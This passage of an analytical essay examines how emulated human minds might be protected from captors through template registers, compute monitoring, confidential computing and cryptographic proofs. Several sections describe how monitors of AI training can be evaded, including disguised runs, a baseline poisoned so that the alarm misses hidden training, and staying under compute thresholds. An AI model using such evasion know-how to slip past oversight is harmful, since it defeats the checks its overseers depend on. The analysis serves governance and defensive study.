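The register could also leak. A template of a few hundred bytes can't contain a mind, so nobody could start an emulation from it, but it might reveal more than its designers intended. Athalye, in *Inverting PhotoDNA*, trained a program that recovers rough faces and body shapes from PhotoDNA hashes, although Microsoft has stated that a hash cannot be turned back into a picture. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, did something similar on a low budget with generative AI. The tools they examined are for victims who submit hashes of their own intimate images so that websites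 can block them, and a leak of those hashes could expose the people they were meant to protect.

A brain template might reveal more about a person than their identity. Finn's team used the same profiles that identified people to predict their scores on a reasoning test, though with a fair amount of error. Preti and colleagues cite studies that link the identifying features to age, sex, handedness and clinical measurements, but they also cite a recent study which found that the connections that identify people are largely separate from those that predict behaviour. If that study is right, designers could choose features that identify a person but reveal little else to a thief. Nobody can check yet whether such features exist at the level of synapses.

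A leaked register would also help captors disguise stolen minds. Someone with a stolen scan file could compare it with the templates at home and keep altering it until it no longer matched. They could do the same if they could submit unlimited files for checking, so the office running the register would have to limit queries and notice when someone kept submitting slightly different versions of the same mind.

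One way to reduce the damage is to make registration voluntary. NCMEC runs the Take It Down service for people who fear that explicit pictures taken of them before they were 18 are circulating. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos. It passes hashes of the files to platforms that have agreed to look for them. A voluntary register of minds would be smaller than a compulsory one, so it would produce fewer false matches and hold less data to steal. It would attract people with a particular reason to worry, such as those who know that a clinic has lost their scan.

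### Comparing lists without showing them

Hawkes and colleagues recommend "secure hash matching" as a remedy for leaks. One well-known method is private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest.

One version works as follows. A hosting company has computed codes from its customers' files, and the register has its templates. The company converts a code into a number h and raises it to a secret power a, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back to h. The register raises the result to its own secret power b and returns it. The register also sends over its templates, each already raised to the power b, and the company raises these to the power a. The order makes no difference:

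(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

A code and a template that were equal at the start are therefore still equal at the end, while all the others look like unrelated random numbers. The company learns which of its files match but not who else has registered, and the register doesn't learn the codes of the company's other files. At 32 bytes per template, eight billion entries would take up only about 256 gigabytes.

This version finds only exact matches, so it will miss a mind that has learned anything. Cryptographers have versions that tolerate small differences, but these need more computing and more messages. Apple tried another approach for photographs in 2021. Its NeuralHash was meant to give similar pictures the same 96-bit code, so that an encrypted comparison could find them. Apple planned to do part of this work on users' devices, but withdrew the plan after strong criticism. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel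 later showed that NeuralHash often gives different codes to pictures that look the same, and sometimes gives the same code to different faces.

As a second safeguard against errors, Apple's system would have decrypted nothing until an account had about 30 matching pictures, because an innocent person is very unlikely to have 30 false matches. This would not carry over directly to minds, because a captor may have only one file. But designers could perhaps compute many small codes, each from a different part of the brain, and require most of them to match. Byrge and Kennedy's finding that small random samples of connections can identify people makes this somewhat plausible. It would also help the system recognise a mind that has changed through learning, as some parts of a brain may hardly change while others change a lot.

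Private set intersection does not protect the register from its own staff, or from a thief who breaks into the office that keeps the templates. States could split each template between offices in several countries, so that nobody could read it without all of them. Even a register that worked perfectly could be misused. A government could add the template of an emulated dissident who had escaped abroad, and every company that checked its files would help to find her.

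The method also needs two willing parties. A hosting company might take part to comply with the law or to avoid a scandal, but the man with a private server would not compare his files with anything. The register would matter in his case only if police seized his machine or he moved the file through a company that checks.

### Minds missing from the register

The largest group without protection would be people who never registered. Some would distrust the register, and others would never hear of it. Somebody whose brain a laboratory had preserved decades earlier might have no living relatives to register her. An abuser who could choose among scan files would choose one that matched no entry in the register, so a voluntary register might shift the danger to people who had not registered.

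Blends are a harder case. Suppose an operator joined parts of two people's scan files and the result worked. A code for the whole brain might differ too much from both originals to match either. Separate codes for different parts could reveal that the memory systems came from one woman and the rest from another, but a court would still have to decide whether the captive was the first woman, the second, both, or a new person who had never been asked for consent.

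Some minds might have no human original. Somebody could generate a brain's wiring by rule, as the Shenzhen simulation does on a coarse scale, or edit an emulation until it was unrecognisable. Police already have a similar problem with child abuse images made by AI. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports about offenders who had such images or had made or tried to make them, not counting a large batch from a company checking its training data. A newly generated image isn't on any list of known images until somebody finds it, and the offender can always generate another.

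For a mind like this, investigators would have no person to look up and no template to compare. They would have to ask whether the program was a mind at all, and they might not be able to tell from its stored file.

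## Whether compute monitoring could recognise a running emulation

Even if investigators couldn't recognise a mind in a stored file, they might notice it running, because a running program uses electricity and memory and needs chips that somebody has bought or rented. Compute monitoring means observing who uses large amounts of computing power and, as far as possible, for what. Researchers have developed it mainly for agreements to limit AI, and nobody has tried it on a brain emulation. Whether it would work depends above all on how large a computer an emulation needs, and the pessimist's argument assumes that one privately owned machine is enough.

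### The size of the machine

The best-known estimates of the computing power an emulation would need come from the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, published by the Future of Humanity Institute. They multiplied the number of parts a model would have to track by the calculations per update and the updates per second. The result depends almost entirely on how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs.

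In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it must model. Modelling groups of neurons means updating about 10¹³ connections 100 times a second, which takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. Modelling individual neurons and the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, they send each other takes about 10¹⁸. Adding the currents along each neuron's branches raises this to 10²², because the model then has 10¹⁵ small compartments, each needing 1,000 operations 10,000 times a second. The list continues down to single molecules, at 10⁴³. Sandberg and Bostrom call the figures "quite debatable", and their inputs for the spiking model actually multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.

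Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations), can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Suppose it delivers 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A spiking model running at the speed of a living brain then needs

10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500 accelerators.

The model also has to fit in memory, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. The table gives both requirements for one real-time run, using the roadmap's estimates.

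| Level of detail | Operations per second | H100s for the arithmetic | Memory (terabytes) | H100s for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 3 | 50 | 625 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2,500 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Currents within neurons | 10²² | 25 million | 10,000 | 125,000 |

The 25 million accelerators in the last row are more than the world has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips by the research group Epoch AI. In a later model of emulation timing, the Future of Humanity Institute reports that a workshop's consensus leaned towards the level of detail in that row, which would make an early emulation less likely.

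The figures in the memory column are less certain than they appear, because an operator could keep part of the model in slower, cheaper memory or store it more compactly. For instance, the 100-terabyte scan file would fit in the memory of 1,250 H100s.

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and give estimates for two cases rather than a single new figure. One case uses very simple spiking neurons, and the other uses neurons with five compartments each. They expect emulating a human brain to need a large cluster in either case, but no larger than the 100,000 H100 chips that the company xAI has assembled. Neither estimate includes the lasting changes in synapses that form new memories, so an emulation that could form them would need more hardware.

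The main revision since the 2008 roadmap is that memory and the links between chips have become the bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with El Capitan, a recent American one, and find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold but memory only 540-fold. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would not hold the roadmap's spiking model.

By the figures of Feng and colleagues, CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation in Shenzhen, sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 1% of the combined peak of the nodes it used, which is about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. An H100 working at 1% of its peak would deliver 10¹³ operations per second, and the spiking model would need 100,000 of them for the arithmetic alone. The estimate of 2,500 H100s is therefore optimistic for current software.

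Better software could reduce the hardware an emulation needs. Many simulations update every neuron and synapse at each time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. An event-driven program computes updates only when a neuron fires, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this could reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. A hundredfold reduction would bring 2,500 accelerators down to 25. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once, and the 2008 roadmap predicted that the two methods would be about equally fast.

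### Eleven halvings

If an emulation needs 2,500 accelerators, halving that requirement eleven times would reduce it to roughly one machine (2,500 ÷ 2¹¹ ≈ 1.2). Peak processing power has been tripling every two years, and at that rate the reduction would take about 14 years. Memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, and at that rate it would take 33. Software that cut the requirement a hundredfold would achieve almost seven of the halvings at once.

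These dates are unreliable. The roadmap's more optimistic trend predicted that a million dollars would buy a real-time spiking model by 2019, but the 2,500 accelerators needed still cost tens of millions. Even so, falling hardware requirements matter for any law that requires people to report large amounts of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of them from 2025. One would monitor any cluster of 16 or more H100s. Two others would require a licence above 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations per second, equivalent to 100 or 1,000 H100s at their theoretical peak. All three rules would cover a cluster of 2,500 accelerators. If the number of accelerators needed halved twice, the cluster would fall below the highest threshold. It would fall below the middle one after five halvings and the lowest after eight.

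That assumes the savings come from more efficient software. If they come from faster chips, the run still uses 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a threshold set in operations per second still covers it. But by then the threshold also covers everyone who owns one of the new machines. A legislature could keep lowering the threshold as emulations needed fewer operations, but each step would cover more people who had nothing to do with emulations.

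Some proposals instead limit the total number of operations used to train an AI model, commonly to 10²⁵. A real-time emulation at 10¹⁸ operations per second would take 116 days to reach that total, so such a limit would not flag it until it had been running for months.

An operator could also stay under a threshold by running the emulation slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, the arithmetic would need only 25 accelerators, although the model would take up just as much memory. The captive would experience less than four days in a year. Thresholds would limit how much suffering a small site could cause, even if they did not prevent it. The earlier example of ten runs at 100 times normal speed would need 2.5 million accelerators, about an eighth of the world's supply.

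### Purchases, power and heat

Sales records are the easiest place to start. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough to run 400 emulations in real time, with 2,500 accelerators each.

Cooling equipment can also reveal a large data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier for satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. An emulation on 2,500 accelerators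 would draw around 2.5 megawatts, so satellites might already miss it.

Electricity records are similarly less useful for finding smaller data centres. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for officials to check one by one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses draw about that much too.

### What a cloud provider knows

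An operator who rents machines reveals much more. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Providers collect this for billing and maintenance, so a monitoring law could build on existing records.

Only two of the eight proposals include identity checks on cloud providers' customers, like those banks carry out. These checks would give police a name once they had some other reason to suspect a run, and would make it harder to rent thousands of accelerators with a stolen credit card. But they would not show what the customer computes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that providers could ask customers to declare their work and then compare the declaration with what the machines appear to be doing,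 though someone running a stolen scan would presumably declare it as brain research.

An operator might try to split the run among several providers so that none of them saw a large customer. This would be difficult with a brain emulation. In CerebroSim, each process sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and sending that traffic between distant data centres would probably slow the run a great deal.

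### Registries, location checks and inspections

Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of where AI chips are, which is feasible because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the chips. Officials could record each chip at the factory and follow it to the data centre. Governments already have some practice with this from export controls.

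A location check could test whether a chip is where its owner says. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. With servers in several places, this might be precise enough to identify the country, which investigators need to know before they can ask for help. An owner could disconnect the chip, but if the rules required regular replies, a missed reply would be a reason to visit.

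Inspectors could visit declared sites. Six of the proposals also provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice checks of suspicious places, but inspectors would still need to know which places to check.

A registry of AI chips has a more basic gap, because emulations can run on other hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis because they are concerned with advanced AI. CerebroSim, which ran on 11.2 million ordinary processor cores, would not have appeared in such a registry. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) notes that ordinary processors remain the most common choice for many neural simulations. It also describes a system of reprogrammable chips that runs a standard model of a small patch of cortex at 20 times biological speed. A registry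 meant to protect emulated people would also have to cover supercomputers and specialised brain-simulation hardware.

### Recognising a program by its power draw

Officials who have found a large computer still need to know what it is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a classifier that used technical records from a research computing centre to distinguish AI programs of ten designs with 95% accuracy. The paper cautions that such studies have covered only a few kinds of hardware.

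More recent work measures electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training (a model learning), inference (a finished model answering) and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Detection of the fourth improved when they added a rule that checks for a brief dip in power.

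The non-AI workloads were small test programs. None simulated a brain, but some resembled parts of a brain simulation, such as calculations on mostly empty tables or many threads updating the same number. The classifier would therefore probably classify an emulation as non-AI work, which an inspector enforcing an AI agreement would ignore. To add a category for emulations, researchers would need to record examples, and the closest they have are simulations like CerebroSim.

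Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that needs no examples of the forbidden work. He recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU while it ran only what its operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 2,500 chips would produce thousands of false alarms a day.

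This method looks much more promising for emulations. If a data centre declared that it was forecasting the weather but ran an emulation, the monitor might well notice, even if nobody had ever recorded an emulation before. But it needs a probe on the operator's hardware and an initial set of recordings that nobody has tampered with. When Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training among the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The tests also covered only one chip and one small model.

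A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Training a large model alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their method detects only a regular rhythm, so other machines with a similar cycle also trigger it.

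An emulation's software probably wouldn't produce such a rhythm, because it would update thousands of times a second, too fast for the meter to detect. But the emulated brain might produce one, since large groups of neurons in the cortex fall silent and fire again roughly once a second in deep sleep. If an event-driven emulation used less power whenever its neurons were quiet, the power use of a sleeping emulated person could conceivably resemble that of a company training a language model. At 100 times normal speed, the person's full sleep-wake cycle would take about 14 minutes and might also show up in power use. Nobody has measured either effect, and a program that updated every neuron at every step would hardly show them.

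Chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and activity, and reading them adds almost no overhead. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's own software reads the counters and could report invented numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers meters inside the chip, with reports that the hardware itself authenticates.

### An emulation or a research model

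A brain simulation should be fairly easy to tell from a language model. Language models keep chips busy with dense blocks of arithmetic. The brain simulator CerebroSim spent much of its effort fetching scattered data from memory, and its messages averaged 357 bytes, well below the several thousand at which network links work best. A provider that saw thousands of processors with full memories, little arithmetic and many tiny messages would have reason to suspect a brain simulation. It could not be sure, because other programs may look similar. Feng and colleagues expect the same techniques to help with models of interacting agents and other irregular programs, which suggests that these use hardware in similar ways. Power draw alone is even less specific. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that it cannot distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation.

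Telling an emulated person from a research model of a brain is much harder, because the two could have the same number of neurons and follow the same equations. CerebroSim can regenerate its connections by rule whenever it needs them, while a particular person's connections would have to be stored. In a test on a small part of the brain, storing the connections took about three times as much memory as regenerating them, but a research model could store its connections too.

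How long the program runs might be a better clue. CerebroSim's main computation took about 49 minutes, while a captive emulation might run for months. An emulated person would normally also need a simulated body and environment. The 2008 roadmap estimates that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion operations per second. That is about the work of one accelerator out of 2,500, so an inspector would have to look for it specifically, and a cruel operator might not provide an environment at all. These clues could justify a visit or a question to the customer, but would be unlikely to justify an arrest.

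### A willing person or a captive

Suppose two emulated people start from the same scan file on separate machines. One has agreed to be there and is rehearsing a play, and the other is being tortured. Both machines hold the same amount of data and solve the same equations. If the software updates every part of the emulation at every step, the two machines should draw almost identical power.

With event-driven software, strong emotions might change how many neurons fire, and therefore how much power the computer draws. But that wouldn't reliably indicate abuse, because people choose to watch frightening films and run exhausting marathons, and a captive who has given up may be very calm. Training a classifier would also require examples of abuse, which could only be made by abusing somebody. Kimpson's approach doesn't need such examples, and it might reveal an undeclared emulation. But if an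 operator declared a lawful run and then mistreated the person in it, the workload would probably still look as expected.

Evidence of consent therefore has to come from a record outside the machine or from the emulated person. Monitoring could help check that she is able to speak. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how customers might prove particular facts about a program without revealing its code or data. An operator could perhaps use such a proof to show that the emulated person had a line to the authorities that the operator could not cut, but it would not show whether she dared to use it.

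### Large sites and small ones

Monitoring has a good chance of detecting a company that runs emulated people on a large scale. Ten runs at 100 times normal speed would draw about 2.5 gigawatts by the arithmetic above. Nobody could hide that from the electricity supplier, and there would be so few sites of this size that inspectors could stay at each one. The worst abuse would then have to happen at sites officials already knew about, unless the host state was protecting those sites.

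Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors could not tell what a site was doing, they could always cut its power. This is a sensible last resort for AI training, but at a site with emulated people, inspectors would first have to pause and save every run, as police would before moving a seized machine.

Small sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computers is the first part of an AI agreement to fail as the amount of computing needed falls. They put the smallest detectable site at about 10,000 H100s, assuming nobody is trying to hide it. If somebody is, they think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice. The 10,000 figure is based on a single study of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But an agency would have to give emulated people a very high priority to search every building that could hold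 a shipping container.

The pessimist's single private machine does not exist yet, and Chomanski's point that energy use would reveal a secret laboratory has some force. It would have very little force after eleven halvings, because one accelerator draws only about a kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater. The owner might have bought it to play games, and the registry might list him among millions of other owners. To learn what the accelerator was running, officials would have to monitor activity inside every such machine.

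## Computation that the host cannot read

Officials who suspect that a rented machine is running an emulation can normally ask the hosting company to look. Customers often encrypt data while they send or store it, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the data in memory before computing with it. Whoever controls the computer can then read that memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware to stop the company from reading it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

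### How a machine can shut out its owner

Suppose a man rents a machine to run a stolen scan file and wants to hide this from the hosting company. He can run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area set aside by the processor. The processor encrypts the memory in this area with keys that the company's software never receives, and it detects tampering from outside.

The man can't see the machine, so the company could be giving him an unprotected one. He asks for attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which software it is running. When the software loads, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement, and signs this with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The man's computer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one he expects. If both checks pass, it sends the key that decrypts the scan file over an encrypted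 connection that ends inside the protected area. The emulation then runs there, and the company sees only encrypted data going in and out.

The company still has its usual billing and traffic records, and it can measure the machine's power use. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that energy use stayed the same or fell slightly when the protection was on, so power monitoring might still expose a false declaration. As Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, a protected area does not guarantee that a program will keep running, so the company can also switch the machine off.

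Intel, AMD and Arm have versions of the technology that stops a host from reading a computation on ordinary processors, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), and Nvidia has built it into its H100 accelerator and the newer B200. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identified the main limitation as the lack of support for several accelerators at once, but Asad and Grunseid have since tested eight B200s in one machine, with encrypted links between them.

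The slowdown is modest but varies. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8% for language models on H100s, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, reduced it to 1 to 3% on B200s, although training a model was 10 to 13% slower and unsuitable settings caused losses of 30 to 40%. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

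An emulation would probably slow down more. Asad and Grunseid found that the slowdown comes from communication rather than calculation. Each small transfer between the processor and the accelerator takes an extra 3 to 6 microseconds, however little data it carries, and the human-scale simulation CerebroSim sent very small messages. Software could bundle these messages. But a real-time emulation on 2,500 accelerators would need more than 300 eight-accelerator machines, and the tests did not cover traffic between machines.

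Physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 also weaken the guarantee when whoever runs the machine has it in their hands.

### Adding numbers without seeing them

Homomorphic encryption needs no trusted chip. Suppose a woman wants a company to add 4 and 5 without learning either number. She picks a secret key, 101, and hides each number by adding a random multiple of the key:

4 + 37 × 101 = 3,741

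5 + 52 × 101 = 5,257

The company receives 3,741 and 5,257, adds them, and returns 8,998. She divides this by 101 and keeps the remainder, 9, so the company has added her 4 and 5 without seeing either number or their sum. Multiplication works too, since 3,741 × 5,257 leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 101.

This toy version is easy to break, and it fails if an answer reaches 101. Real schemes are far more elaborate. The kind that researchers use for AI models allows only a limited number of multiplications before a slow step called bootstrapping is needed to allow more, as Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*. With bootstrapping, a computation can go on indefinitely.

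Computing on encrypted data is much slower than computing on unencrypted data. Fan and colleagues ran a language model with eight billion parameters on an encrypted text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which took 366.4 seconds on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a similar task. Without encryption, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹² for the whole text. An H100 that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about five milliseconds, so even the 94.5-second run is nearly 20,000 times slower. On ordinary processors, *WHET* (2026) gives a slowdown factor of over 30,000 for a network that recognises images.

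If the same factor applied to an emulation, one that needed 2,500 accelerators for real time would need

2,500 × 20,000 = 50 million accelerators,

more than twice as many frontier AI chips as Epoch AI has counted in the world. If the operator had only the 2,500, a captive would experience about 26 minutes in a year. On a single accelerator she would experience less than a second.

Even this is optimistic, because Fan and colleagues encrypted only the text and left the model readable. The secret part of an emulation is its wiring, which would also need encryption. A neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, and these schemes can only approximate this comparison with long chains of additions and multiplications. Event-driven software would no longer save any work, because a computer can't skip silent neurons if it can't read which ones are silent. *Rosemary* (2026) also puts the extra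 memory at 1,000 to 100,000 times the original. At the lower figure, a 100-terabyte scan file would grow to 100 petabytes, almost nineteen times the fast memory of the supercomputer El Capitan.

The methods are improving, but even after a hundredfold gain, a captive would experience less than two days a year on those 2,500 accelerators. For the foreseeable future, an operator who wants to hide a run from a hosting company would use confidential computing. An operator with a private server needs neither technology, because there is no hosting company to hide the run from.

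### Secrecy for captors and captives

A protected area prevents an honest host from giving most of the help it otherwise could. The host can't compare a scan file with a register of protected minds if it can't read the file. If police later charge the host with assisting the operator, it can truthfully say that it had no way of knowing.

But an emulated person who lives in a rented data centre has good reason to want the same protection. Without it, any technician with enough access could copy her. Steve Witham raised this problem on the mailing list of the cypherpunks, programmers who hoped to protect privacy with cryptography. In *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?* (1993), he asked how someone preparing to be uploaded could make sure of their privacy afterwards, and whether anything could stop "the bad guys from copying you and torturing information out of the copy". He found the question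 hard even assuming strong cryptography and tamper-proof computers. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) expresses a similar wish for "encrypted consciousness" to prevent simulated hells.

Attestation answers only part of Witham's question, because it convinces only someone outside the machine. An emulated person perceives whatever her software shows her, so a captor could show her a forged certificate. She would have to rely on a friend or official outside to check the machine before sending the key. Encryption keeps strangers from reading her saved state but not from copying it. A host could start a second run from the same encrypted save unless something stopped the second machine from getting the key.

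Whom the hardware protects depends mainly on who chose the software inside the protected area. It can protect an emulated person from the host if she or her trustee chose the software, but it can also protect a captor from the police if he chose it.

### Turning attestation into proof of compliance

A law could take that choice away from captors by requiring approved software. The procedure might work like this:

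1. An official body examines a program for running emulations and publishes its measurement. The program keeps to the terms of the emulated person's consent, gives her a line to the authorities that the operator can't cut, and pauses the run if she asks.
2. The custodian of her scan file encrypts it and gives the key to a key service, which runs in a protected area of its own.
3. A host that wants to start a run sends the key service an attestation. The service releases the key only if the measurement belongs to an approved program and her consent allows another run.
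4. The service records the release in a log that nobody can alter without detection.
5. Inspectors check the attestation and the log. They learn that approved software is running, but nothing about her thoughts.

Shiina and colleagues have built something similar for conversations with AI systems. Their key service releases the key to a saved conversation only to software with the right measurement. Before any of a user's data leaves the protected area for the company or a third party, the system logs the exact data, the recipient and the reason, and the user can read the log later. This made test tasks take about 0.5% longer. An emulated person could learn from a log like this about every copy of her memories that had left the machine.

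The approved program could also raise an alarm without exposing her. OpenAI has been testing a system with business customers in which software reviews conversations that OpenAI's staff can't see, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A diagram in OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* shows staff receiving only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. For an emulation, the category might be "wants to leave" or "cannot reach the authorities". But the customer here would be the operator, so the alert would have to go to the authorities whether or not he agreed.

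This is fairly close to existing technology, though regulators could not adopt it immediately. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show that a safeguard ran alongside an AI agent. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply within two to three years with a rule requiring attestation whenever they run AI models.

A hosting company might ask every customer with a protected area for an attestation that it runs approved software. But the attestation measures only the software that loads at the start, and a general-purpose program can fetch a scan file an hour later without changing the measurement. The company would have to exclude programs that accept new code from its approved list, which would rule out much of what banks and hospitals run. It would be more sensible to require approved software only for customers who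 rent enough protected hardware to run an emulation. That would work as long as emulations need thousands of accelerators.

Proof that one machine complies does not show that a host has no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that refuse to run anything a regulator has not approved, which would extend the check to undeclared sites. It warns that making such chips tamper-proof faces major technical challenges. The chips would also have to either recognise an emulation or block every unapproved program, and blocking everything unapproved would give regulators control over all computing on those chips.

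### Who has to be honest

Inspectors who rely on attestation trust the manufacturer to guard its signing keys and to write sound firmware. A government that could order a manufacturer to sign false statements could use them to hide its own laboratories. Inspectors also trust whoever reviewed the approved program, because a measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it treats anyone well. Shiina and colleagues leave out attacks that infer secrets from timing, which would matter to an emulated person whose thoughts affect how long each step takes.

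In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. All three would be more serious for emulations. If the office withdrew approval from a faulty program, the key service would stop releasing keys to it, and emulated people who depended on that program could not restart after a power cut until somebody approved a new version.

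### Proof without trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, can remove the need to trust the manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies such proofs to companies that sell access to secret AI models. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model without disclosing it. After each answer, it publishes a proof that the committed model produced the answer, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer. A host could similarly commit to an approved program and a scan file, then prove that it had followed the program's rules at each step.

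These proofs take far more work than the computation itself. Song cites a factor of 71 to 93 for an earlier system that proves every step. At that rate, a real-time emulation running on 2,500 accelerators would need roughly 180,000 to 230,000 more for the proofs. Proving is getting faster, though. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter and token 40 to 64 times shorter than those of an older system, partly because of faster hardware. Its system doesn't yet keep anything secret.

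Song reduces the work of proving a computation by checking random samples. At the standard setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. This is tolerable for catching a company that saves money by using a cheaper model, but it would be useless for protecting someone whose captor needs only an hour a day. Lowering the share that could be skipped to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

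Proofs would have two further limits even if producing them took no computation. Whoever makes the proof has to read the data, so the technique hides the emulated person from inspectors but not from the host, unless the host computes the proof inside a protected area. A proof that a lawful run took place also does not rule out a prohibited run of the same file elsewhere.

### A mind that nobody can read

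Homomorphic encryption is too slow for emulations, but it raises the questions of whether an encrypted simulation of a brain would contain a person and what outsiders could ever know about it. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. A computer simulates a person's brain entirely under homomorphic encryption, and the only decryption key is in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to be turning one random string into another.

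Without the key, nobody could tell what the encrypted data contains by examining it, because it looks random to any test that finishes in a reasonable time. In the language model experiments, however, the company running the model knows its structure and each operation it performs, and only the values are secret. A host in Drucker's case might likewise recognise a program for simulating brains. The host could not tell whether the encrypted file held a woman's brain or meaningless numbers, but a receipt for a stolen scan file, or a witness who saw the operator encrypt it, might show which it held.

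*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* argues that she would be conscious if any digital computer can be. When the key is beside the computer, encryption is just one more layer of software, and it would be odd if a company could spare its emulated workers the experience of work by encrypting them and decrypting the results. Moving the key a centimetre further away doesn't seem able to end her consciousness, and neither does any later centimetre, even if the key ends up a light-year away. Destroying the key there surely can't end her experience either, because the event is too distant to affect her.

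The argument's first step is probably its weakest. Someone could accept that an ordinary emulation is conscious but think encryption changes the computation too much for an encrypted one to be conscious. A post titled *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* asks how a mind could have access to its own states without the key. One answer is that each encrypted state leads to the next as the original states would have, so the mind never has to decrypt them, any more than a brain needs a code book to read its own neurons.

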